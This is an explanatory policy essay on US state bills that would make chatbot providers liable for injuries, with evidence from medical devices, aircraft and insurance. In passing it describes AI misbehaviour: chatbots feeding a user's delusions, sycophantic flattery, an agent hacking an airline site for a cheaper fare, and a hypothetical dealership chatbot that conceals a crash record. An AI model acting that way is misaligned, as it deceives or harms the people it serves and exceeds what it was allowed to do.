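Several of the bills that would classify chatbots as products share a template, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026). They wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children. Legislators in seven states had introduced versions by July, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). Two Democrats in Congress introduced a federal version that month, which would not affect state laws or pending lawsuits.

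The very short liability section of Winters and colleagues' template would require chatbot providers to make sure their products don't injure anyone. A provider would have to pay for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if it took all reasonable care and had no contract with that user. The section ends with "Chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability actions," which would settle a question on which the judge in *Garcia* ruled only at an early stage of the case. Most of the rest of the template concerns privacy and disclosure. For example, providers couldn't use people's chats to target advertisements, and a user could claim $5,000 for each breach of the privacy rules without proving a larger loss.

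The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), or HB 5044, keeps only the liability section. It is two pages long and leaves some important questions open.

HB 5044 doesn't make clear whether an injured person would have to prove a defect. Strict liability normally requires a defect but not carelessness. The bill makes chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", which suggests that the usual rule applies. But its next paragraph makes a provider liable for "any injury it causes a user" and doesn't mention defects. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a woman that a common painkiller is safe with her other medicines, and she has a rare allergic reaction to it. She loses if she has to prove a defect, but otherwise the company might have to pay her hospital bills even though its advice was good.

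The bill's sponsor, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, wants chatbots to meet "exactly the same standard we apply to any other dangerous product", according to the Illinois House Democrats. That standard would require a defect, and the legislature could add a sentence to the bill to make this clear.

The bill also leaves unclear whom it protects. It defines a user as "any natural person, regardless of age", without requiring that the person ever used the chatbot. A woman whose son attacked her after a chatbot fed his delusions could argue that she qualifies. Maryland's HB 1250 is clearer. It covers only someone who "interacts or engages directly with a chatbot", so she couldn't use its strict liability rule.

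The bill also defines providers broadly, to include anyone who makes a chatbot available. A small shop that adds a chatbot to its website would therefore be as liable as the company that built the model, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost between them.

In the spring of 2026, Illinois senators were negotiating a frontier safety law modelled on those of California and New York, while the House held hearings on several other AI bills, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The safety law passed. HB 5044 had gone back to the Rules Committee on 27 March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5044* (2026). A hearing on it in May did not lead to a vote to send it to the full House.

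At that hearing, Kara Williams of EPIC, who helped write the template, called the bill an important step toward "justice for people who have suffered severe harm" (EPIC, 2026). NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, replied that a chatbot is unlike a defective brake pad because its answers depend on context and nobody can fully predict them. It called the result "unlimited liability for unforeseeable harms".

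A company can still plan for the cost of injuries without predicting which answers will cause them. Suppose a chatbot has two million users in Illinois and seriously injures 20 of them a year, at an average cost of $250,000. The company would owe $5 million a year, or $2.50 per user, and could insure against that. NetChoice's objection is stronger when a single flaw affects everyone at once. If a bad update injured 2,000 people before anyone noticed, the company would owe $500 million. Insurers find that kind of risk much harder to price than scattered accidents, and chatbots are prone to it because so many people use the same model.

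New Jersey's A5607 is the bill most likely to advance soon. It was introduced on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would cover customer service and productivity chatbots as well as companions. Companies would face penalties of $5,000 for each violation of its specific requirements, and users could sue for their actual losses and legal fees. An earlier New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose $20,000 penalties on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct. It would excuse a company that had made reasonable efforts, which A5607 would not do when a chatbot injures someone.

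### The hearings in Maryland

Maryland debated these ideas most fully. The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), or HB 1250, would have treated a chatbot as a product that its developer and operator must "ensure does not injure or harm a user". They could have been strictly liable if the chatbot harmed someone who used it. Breaking the bill's privacy, testing or warning rules would also have violated the state's consumer protection statute, and a person harmed by a knowing violation could have won punitive damages of up to three times their actual losses.

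In *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America in Support of Maryland Chatbot*, Ben Winters (2026) argued that people hurt by a chatbot without simple safeguards should be able to sue its manufacturer, just as the owner of a clothes dryer can sue if a faulty heat sensor starts a fire. He wanted the statute to make this clear so it would not be "a litigation argument every time". Todd Minor, a Maryland father whose son died in 2019 after an online challenge, told the committee that even vigilant parents can't always keep their children safe online.

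The state attorney general's consumer protection division supported the idea of the bill and particularly welcomed private lawsuits, because it had limited resources to enforce the rules itself. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), enforcement would have required five more staff, costing about $523,000 in the first year. Five people probably could not investigate every complaint about a technology that a large share of the state's residents use.

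Opponents mostly attacked the bill's breadth. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, pointed out that a maths tutor and a parcel-tracking bot would have the same duty as a companion chatbot. It described that duty as "effectively an absolute guarantee". CTIA, which represents wireless companies, predicted class actions that would benefit lawyers more than consumers. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce expected companies to withdraw from the state or remove useful features.

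The duty does look absolute on its own, and the bill left "harm" undefined. But the bill also listed claims for design, manufacturing and marketing defects, so a judge might well have treated it as ordinary product liability. Lawyers would have argued over this in the first few cases, which Winters wanted to avoid.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed HB 1250, misquoted the bill to the committee. It said that HB 1250 "as written" held providers liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care and even if they had not supplied the chatbot directly. Those phrases come from the advocacy groups' template and do not appear in HB 1250. Still, the association's broader complaint, that companies would be liable despite every precaution, fairly described strict liability.

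The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill restricted free speech. Williams wrote that it "does not restrict or regulate any content or expression", and Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told the committee that it regulated safety and conduct. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, replied that courts don't impose strict liability for the ideas in books or films. Its members also use AI to voice game characters, and they objected to interrupting players every hour with a warning that a character isn't human.

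Most of the bill concerned data, warnings and testing, but it also regulated content by prohibiting chatbots capable of giving medical, legal or financial advice in violation of the state's licensing laws. TechNet, another industry group, asked whether a chatbot could still explain a medical bill. The template avoids most of this problem because it only stops companies from presenting a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's. Declaring a chatbot to be a product would not decide the First Amendment question, because state product liability law cannot override the Constitution.

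Several groups wanted exemptions from the bill rather than its defeat. Banks and insurers argued that they were already regulated. Maryland's counties, which are considering AI tools to handle non-emergency calls, didn't want to test them every month and publish the results. The bill already exempted state and local government from its liability section, so people harmed by a public agency's chatbot would have gained no new claim for damages.

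The Maryland Tech Council asked legislators to wait for a state working group on AI. The legislature had created the group the year before and expected its first report by July, but the group hadn't met by early March.

Many of the same people testified on the Senate version, SB 827, nine days later. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026), retailers and advertisers joined the opponents. Neither committee voted on its bill. The Maryland General Assembly's own index, *Liability*, shows no action on HB 1250 or SB 827 after their hearings and no chapter number for either, which a bill receives when it becomes law. BillTracker's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) mistakenly lists HB 1250 as "Chaptered", meaning that it became law.

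### Wider product liability bills

Delegate Robin Grammer's HB 712 (Maryland General Assembly, *Civil Actions*, 2026) covered many more AI systems but made claims harder to prove. It applied to generative AI and to "high-impact" systems, such as those that control medical devices or decide who gets a job or a home. To win a claim of defective design, an injured person would have had to show that the developer was careless and knew or should have known about the defect, and that a practical alternative design existed.

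The bill defined harm unusually broadly. It included financial and reputational injury, which could have helped people get around the economic loss rule. Davone Jackson, who lost his housing after a screening tool attached a false arrest record to his name, would have had a much clearer claim against the tool's developer under this bill than under a chatbot bill. Harm also included a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, which might cover some effects of sycophancy. The bill also treated "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that it had never intended them.

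Maryland is one of the few states where injured people who were even slightly careless cannot recover damages for negligence. HB 712 would have instead reduced their damages in proportion to their fault. That change could matter more to many chatbot users than whether liability is strict.

In return, a court would have presumed a developer's product safe if the developer had tested it according to "industry best practices", reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible, and disclosed the remaining ones directly to customers. This presumption resembles the weaker kind of safe harbour, which an injured person can overcome with evidence. It also has the weakness that Judge Hand identified in the tugboat case, which is that an industry's best practices may not be very good.

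The bill contained at least one apparent error. To win a design claim, an injured person would have had to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable unintended uses. Proof of that would normally help the developer, so Grammer presumably meant to require proof that the developer had failed to account for them. A court might have corrected the error had the bill passed, but it lapsed after a single hearing.

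The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 488* was much narrower. Georgia's strict liability law applies to "personal property", meaning movable goods, and the bill would have put generative AI in that category only when a minor was injured. It would have made sellers liable along with manufacturers, and courts would have presumed that both had a duty to warn about the risk. Even minors might have had trouble making a claim, because the bill referred to the condition of an AI system "when sold", and many children use free chatbots.

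The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 covers only catastrophic harm from frontier models, so it would do nothing about everyday wrong answers. The group became widely known in 2023 for demanding a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. A pause would need the support of national governments, whereas a single legislature can change its state's liability law. Because a catastrophe would probably injure people in many states, even one large state's law could affect how a developer behaves everywhere. The bill would probably need compulsory insurance too, for the same reasons as Weil's proposal.

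### Judging an AI as if it were a person

Rhode Island's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), would make developers liable for some injuries their AI systems cause, whether or not AI counts as a product. If a system injures someone by doing something that would count as negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime when done by "an adult human of sound mind", its developer would have to pay for the injuries, however careful the developer was. The developer wouldn't be liable under this rule if a user, or a company that modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it through carelessness. The rule also wouldn't apply to defamation.

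Liability for many wrongs depends on what someone knew or intended. Suppose a dealership's chatbot tells a buyer that a used car has never been in a crash, although the chatbot has a record of one. A salesman who did that would probably be lying. The bill would have a court presume that the chatbot had the same state of mind as the salesman. It would also bar the defence that AI systems can't have mental states. The developer could still persuade a jury otherwise, perhaps with logs showing that the chatbot never opened the crash record.

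This would help people hacked by AI agents. They would not have to prove that the company intended its agent to break in, only that a person who took the same steps would have intended to break in.

The bill makes a large exception for what it calls a "capabilities failure", in which an AI falls short of what its user expected but does nothing that would be a civil wrong or a crime if a person did it. The exception covers an agent that is asked to book the cheapest flight and misses a cheaper one, but not an agent that hacks the airline's website to get a lower fare. The bill therefore comes close to writing the distinction between unreliable and misaligned AI into law. A jury doesn't have to work out what went on inside the model, which is difficult, because it only has to compare the model's behaviour with a person's.

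The exception could leave users of unreliable products worse off than having no new law. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) made a capabilities failure a defence "to strict liability" only. The bill's 2026 version makes it an "absolute defense", including against claims under existing statutes and judge-made law. Under that version, a company that did no testing and sold a product that worked very badly might defeat an ordinary negligence claim that it would lose today. The bill gives developers a second absolute defence if they can show that their AI met the standard of care for people who do the same job.

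The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H 8052. It argued that a developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how other companies use its model, and that each company should be responsible for the steps it controls. The bill already partly did this by excusing the developer when another company's careless modification caused the harm. The coalition also described the bill as covering only harm to people who weren't using the AI, but that limit is in the 2025 version, not the 2026 one. A House committee set the bill aside for further study on 26 March, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Rhode Island bills set aside this way usually don't pass that year.

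California's AB 316 takes a much smaller step. A company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out arguments like Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, and companies keep their other defences. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A careful company can therefore still win a negligence case, even if its AI behaved very badly. Maryland's HB 712 included almost the same rule.

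Illinois's SB 3368 would bar companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot's incorrect or misleading information causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm, according to ISACo's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a summary by an association of Illinois counties. The bill might have helped the bridal designer who relied on ChatGPT's contracts, if she lived in Illinois. She would still have needed a claim such as misrepresentation, but OpenAI couldn't have used its terms of service to limit what it owed her. The bill's last recorded step was a referral to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3368* (2026).

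### A wrong dose under three bills

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of bill could matter. A man has just started taking methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients take it once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal, a mistake pharmacists know to watch for. He has thrown away the packaging, so he asks a popular chatbot how often to take his tablets, and it tells him to take them daily. He survives, but his medical expenses and lost wages total $300,000.

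The company had tested the chatbot on thousands of questions about medicines, and a notice under the chat window warned that the chatbot could make mistakes. A jury would find the man 20% at fault for not calling his pharmacist.

| Bill | What he would have to prove | The company's best argument | What he might receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 5044 | That the advice caused his injury, and possibly that the chatbot was defective | One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect | Up to $300,000, plus legal fees |
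| Maryland HB 712 | That the company was careless, should have known of the defect and had a practical alternative | Its documented testing means a court should presume the chatbot safe | $240,000 or nothing |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | That a person who gave the same advice would have been negligent | The chatbot is not a pharmacist | Up to $300,000, or nothing even under existing law |

In Illinois, the plaintiff would have an easy case if the statute didn't require a defect. If it did, he could propose an alternative design, such as a filter that checks answers about medicines people take weekly. The filter would be cheap, and the danger is well known. The company's testing wouldn't protect it from liability either way.

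The same filter would be his best evidence under HB 712, but he would also have to overcome the presumption that the chatbot was safe. The presumption requires the company to have reduced foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", and he could argue that it had not, since it had missed one of the best-known dosing errors in medicine. A failure-to-warn claim would be weaker. The bill gives the company a defence if the danger was open and obvious to a user aged 17 or over, and the company would point to its notice.

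Even so, HB 712 could leave him better off than Maryland's current negligence law. Under that law, his 20% share of the fault would bar him from recovering anything, while the bill would only reduce his damages by $60,000.

The Rhode Island case depends on whom the court compares the chatbot with. A pharmacist who told a patient to take methotrexate daily would almost certainly be negligent, so if the court compared the chatbot with a pharmacist, the man would win however carefully the company had tested it. The company would prefer a comparison with a well-meaning neighbour who looked up the answer and misread it, since a neighbour might have no legal duty to get it right. If the court accepted that comparison, the error would be a capabilities failure, and the man would lose this claim and every other claim against the developer, even if he proved that a cheap filter would have protected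 him.

The chatbot might also make this mistake far less often than pharmacists do. Dickinson discusses a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis to compare an AI's overall record with that of everyone who does the same task. Under that standard, the company would then win. H 8052 seems to look at the particular conduct that injured the man. Negligence law does the same with people, so a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for leaving a sponge inside a patient.

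The result could change again if the man's wife had asked the chatbot and passed on its answer. He could still sue under HB 712, which lets any harmed person bring a claim. In Illinois, his claim would depend on the bill's odd definition of a user. He could not use the strict liability rule in Maryland's HB 1250, because he never interacted with the chatbot.

### What states have enacted

The chatbot laws that states have passed mostly cover warnings, children and suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. An operator must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also follow a published procedure when users express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows are minors to take a break.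 New York's earlier law on companion chatbots also requires disclosures and a procedure for users who may harm themselves. The state's legislature has since approved a bill against "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for children, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*.

Oregon, Washington, Colorado and Hawaii have also passed chatbot safety laws. These laws regulate particular features and practices, so a company can comply and still sell a chatbot that gives bad advice.

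The laws differ in who can enforce them. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and keeps any other legal claims. Oregon also lets individuals sue, as does Washington through its consumer protection statute. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law, so a family there would have to sue under product liability or negligence.

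SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, some voice assistants, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. Some child safety groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support after late amendments they considered too favourable to industry. The bill's supporters could reply that a law with exemptions still protects more children than a stronger bill that doesn't pass.

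The same dispute came up in Maryland. HB 952, a narrower bill on companion chatbots, would have required safety procedures and extra protection for minors, without classifying chatbots as products. The Motion Picture Association told legislators that it preferred HB 952 to HB 1250, and proposed exemptions much like California's. Williams's group, EPIC, took the opposite view, calling HB 952 "unworkable, ineffective" without major amendments, partly because it didn't cover all the chatbots that were causing harm.

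An industry group's preference for a bill is a reason to read the exemptions carefully, but it doesn't prove that the group wrote the bill or that the bill is bad. Advocacy groups also write legislation, as HB 5044 shows. At least one Maryland legislator, Lily Qi, supported both approaches. She was the lead sponsor of HB 1250 and a co-sponsor of HB 952.

HB 952, the narrower bill, got further. The House passed it 123 to 4 on 21 March, and a Senate committee held a hearing on it five days later but took no further action, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026).

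None of SB 243's duties concerns the accuracy of medical advice. If the man who took methotrexate every day lived in California, he would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law. AB 316 would stop the company from blaming the chatbot, but he would still have to prove his case.

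## Whether liability makes products safer

Supporters of these bills expect companies to sell safer AI if they have to pay for the injuries it causes. Economists have looked for that effect in aircraft, cars, vaccines and medical devices, and have often failed to find it. There is much less evidence on AI.

### Medical devices before and after lawsuits

Some of the best evidence in favour of liability comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, tracked 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, with 215,483 individual cases in total. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, during which a company was about 40% less likely to apply for permission to sell a new device of the kind being litigated. Applications recovered soon afterwards, and the company's other product lines didn't suffer.

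The newer devices also seemed safer. Those introduced during the litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. Companies filed more safety-related patents during the litigation.

Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so some devices may have had fewer reported injuries only because fewer people used them. Lawsuits also tend to follow unusually bad products, so a company's next product would probably have been better even without a lawsuit.

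An AI company can respond much faster than a device maker because it can change a chatbot in a week, and it probably couldn't stay in business if it slowed its releases for seven years. But it may face less pressure. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as reports of injuries and malfunctions accumulated in the FDA's public database. Reports in a second database, which the agency kept from the public until 2019, had no such effect. No American regulator runs a comparable public database for chatbots, and the conversations that would reveal an injury are mostly on the company's servers.

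A lawsuit can also make a company wary of fixing its product, because a new design may help prove that the old one was defective. Federal courts generally don't allow a later fix to be used as proof of a defect. California's highest court has allowed it in strict liability cases since 1974, reasoning that a mass producer wouldn't risk many more injuries just to keep evidence from a jury. Most of the suits over ChatGPT are in California, so they are a test of that reasoning.

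*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined research spending, rather than injuries, at American manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average level, those costs raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. At very high levels, they reduced innovation. The result suggests that moderate liability encourages companies to look for better designs, but innovative companies may also take more risks and so get sued more. It's hard to apply the 15% to AI developers, which already spend heavily on research for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

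### When suppliers stop selling

Liability can do more damage when it falls on a supplier. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and many patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Makers of polymers and silicone became reluctant to sell to any implant company. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents on other kinds of implant then fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

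They say the same thing could happen in AI, because suppliers can't easily predict the harm and many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt. The firm that licensed its model for the symptom checker is in much the same position as DuPont. If health apps brought in 1% of its revenue and half of its lawsuits, it could forbid medical uses and lose little revenue.

The comparison with DuPont has limits. An app company that lost access to one model could switch to another whose weights anyone can download and no supplier can take back. A model's developer may also be the only company able to correct the model's medical mistakes, while DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant. A liability exemption as broad as the one Congress gave DuPont would remove the developer's reason to correct those mistakes.

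### Pilots who could no longer sue

A 1994 federal law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the aircraft reached 18 years old, creating something close to an experiment. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. After owners lost the right to sue, they flew less, especially at night, and they and their pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok's blog post on the published version of the paper.

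Manufacturers had designed these aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so the study measures only how carefully people flew and maintained them. It doesn't show that liability leads manufacturers to build worse planes. Chatbot users have less control over the danger. The woman with the symptom checker couldn't inspect the model the way a pilot can inspect an engine, and she had probably never thought about whether she could sue. The effect might be larger for a hospital that buys AI summaries, because it would have more reason to check the summaries if it couldn't recover damages from the vendor.

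Liability can also reduce safety by making new products expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%, and some people turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Chatbot users don't keep using old models in the same way, because the developer usually replaces them for everyone. But a teenager who finds ChatGPT too restrictive can download a model with no safeguards, which is roughly equivalent to switching to a homebuilt plane.

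### Do markets and regulators already do enough?

Steven Shavell developed much of the economic theory of strict liability, but he doubts that product liability is worth its cost for many products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that companies already have strong reasons to make widely sold products safe. One reason is that customers leave after a scandal. When contaminated Tylenol capsules killed seven people in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Another is that regulators set safety standards for cars, drugs and aircraft. The safety benefit of liability is therefore only what it adds to the effect of these pressures.

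The reviewed studies found that liability added little to product safety. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham's study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect from liability.

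Lawsuits are also expensive. For every dollar that injured people receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares this to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), a response to two law professors, objects that the aircraft, car and vaccine studies measured what happened when courts moved from negligence to stricter liability, so they can't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Graham also wrote case studies of particular car defects and concluded that lawsuits had sometimes sped up a repair. Vaccines are an odd test because biology and regulation leave their makers few ways to change the design.

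Goldberg and Zipursky also defend liability as a way to compensate injured people. In one of their examples, a man injured in a car crash has $70,000 in losses that his insurance doesn't cover. He settles for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after paying his lawyer and reimbursing his insurer. That is an expensive way to get him $30,000, but he may badly need it.

Goldberg and Zipursky add that lawsuits strengthen the other pressures on a company, because a suit can uncover a danger that reporters and regulators then pursue. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this happens, but expect problems with widely sold products to become known even without lawsuits. They also point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates.

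Both sides are arguing from poor data. Liability could prevent a tenth of all injuries from defective products without a visible change in national accident figures, since most accidents have other causes. But people who want liability to be the main way of governing AI need better evidence than the possibility of an undetected effect.

The case for scepticism about liability is weaker for chatbots than for cars. No American agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before release. Polinsky and Shavell concede that customers respond weakly when an injury is rare, delayed or hard to trace to the product, and injuries from bad advice are often all three. Customers may even prefer the more dangerous version, as many did with the flattering GPT-4o. Polinsky and Shavell also see a stronger case for liability when a product sells in small numbers or the victim is a stranger to the company.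 The first condition applies to a little-known symptom checker and the second to the attack on Hugging Face.

### What chatbot companies changed, and when

Nobody appears to have done for AI what Galasso and Luo did for medical devices, by comparing products before and after lawsuits. What is available is a set of dates:

| Change | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces new protections for minors, 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia's, the same day | Press coverage of her son's death |
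| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families', three days earlier | A Texas investigation, announced the same day |
| OpenAI launches parental controls, 29 September 2025 | The Raines', five weeks earlier | An FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing that month |
| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s, 29 October 2025 | Several more families', in September | The FTC inquiry, California's new chatbot law and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
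| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, 18 August 2026 | Florida's, and a growing number from families | State investigations and chatbot bills |

OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, despite the risk that the promise could be used as evidence against it. The company said the work was already under way. When Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators but didn't mention lawsuits. That omission isn't strong evidence that the lawsuits didn't influence the decision, because the families' lawyers could have quoted any admission that they did.

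OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT amid both lawsuits and proposed legislation. *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) mentions a series of lawsuits over young people's injuries and deaths, and *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills. A company that expected some of those bills to pass had a reason to act even if it expected to win every lawsuit.

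Meta offers a rough comparison, since it didn't face a similar series of family lawsuits over its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta was training them to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers. Bad publicity and angry senators may therefore be enough to make a company change its product. However, Meta was already fighting many lawsuits over social media, and it could see the ones against Character.AI.

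These causes may be impossible to separate, for the reason Goldberg and Zipursky give. Much of the press coverage of the two boys' deaths began with their parents' lawsuits. Garcia campaigned for California's law, and she and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing. Without the lawsuits, some of the other pressure might not have existed.

### Did the changes reduce harm?

There is little evidence that these changes protected anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But this was OpenAI's own test, and it measured replies rather than injuries. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. If 1% of them received a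 dangerous reply, that would be more than 10,000 people a week.

The parental controls have had less testing. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a trial with deliberately high-risk conversations in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the trial shows that the alerts can fail. The controls also depended on parents setting them up. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI will try to enrol all young users in the new teen version automatically. That version may therefore reach children whose parents never linked an account.

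Even a large safety benefit from liability would be hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year on average and a new safeguard cuts that to five. If researchers counted five deaths in the following year, they couldn't be confident that the safeguard had worked, because there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer deaths without it. They would also have to decide which deaths the chatbot had contributed to. And teenagers who lose access to one chatbot may move to another that researchers aren't tracking.

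Character.AI went bankrupt by October 2026, as Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. The bankruptcy followed settlements with Garcia and other families, but that doesn't prove that lawsuits caused it. According to Brinsa, one would-be buyer is offering $10 million for assets that include the app and records of users' conversations. Bankruptcy courts often let buyers take a company's assets free of most old claims, so a new owner might be liable only for injuries after the sale. It could also drop safeguards that Character.AI had adopted voluntarily, unless a statute required them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) uses the company's history to argue for a duty of care written into law instead of voluntary commitments.

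### Whether insurers reward safer design

Insurance could turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium that is lower for safer products. So far, many insurers seem more interested in avoiding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add from January 2026 to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries to other people. The broadest excludes physical injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, while a narrower one leaves physical injury covered. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for other kinds of policy that applies to almost any use of AI.

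An insurance exclusion does not reward good design, because careful and careless companies lose the same cover. It may still have some effect, since a clinic that discovers its insurance excludes an AI symptom checker might drop the product or ask its maker to pay for any injuries.

Specialist insurance is more promising. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for AI that performs worse than expected. It assesses each model before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance to companies that pass. These insurers have a direct interest in finding flaws, but none appears to have published figures on how much a safer design lowers the premium.

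Insurers can't rely on past claims to set a discount for careful companies. Suppose two companies sell symptom checkers, and each claim for a missed emergency costs $500,000. The careless company averages 0.8 claims a year, or $400,000, and the careful one averages half that. In any given year, the careless company has a 45% chance of no claims, compared with 67% for the careful one. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would charge both about $300,000 plus its own costs, so the careful company would subsidise its rival. Testing the apps would reveal the difference sooner, but each update could make the results out of date.

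Insurers have pressed businesses to improve their computer security. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many refused to cover businesses that let staff log in remotely with only a password. Requiring a second proof of identity was a well-understood precaution and easy to check. Insurers could check about as easily whether an AI agent needs a person's permission before deleting a database, but they will find it much harder to judge whether a chatbot is too agreeable.

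### Precautions that protect only the company

Companies can respond to liability without making anyone safer, most cheaply by adding disclaimers. OpenAI's usage policies forbid people from using its models for tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional, although ChatGPT readily answers questions on both subjects. Sonali Sharma of Stanford and her colleagues found that warnings in the answers themselves had almost disappeared, from about 26% of AI answers to medical questions in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Most of the lawsuits came after that, so companies may yet bring the warnings back.

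Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Families and school districts suing Meta allege that it dropped a 2020 study after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. An AI company that feared similar suits could decide not to study whether heavy users become more isolated. A legal duty to run such tests would weaken that temptation, because a company without results would be breaking the law.

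Liability may also make products too cautious. If a symptom checker misses a heart attack, its maker might owe $600,000. If it sends someone to hospital unnecessarily, the patient pays perhaps $1,500 and the company pays nothing. If only these two costs mattered, the app should recommend hospital when the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 400. A company that considered only its own costs would have the app recommend hospital at much lower odds.

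Doctors seem to respond to the threat of liability with excessive caution. In a 1996 study of elderly heart patients, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that laws limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Chatbot companies have a stronger reason than doctors to resist excessive caution, because users quickly abandon a product that keeps refusing to help.

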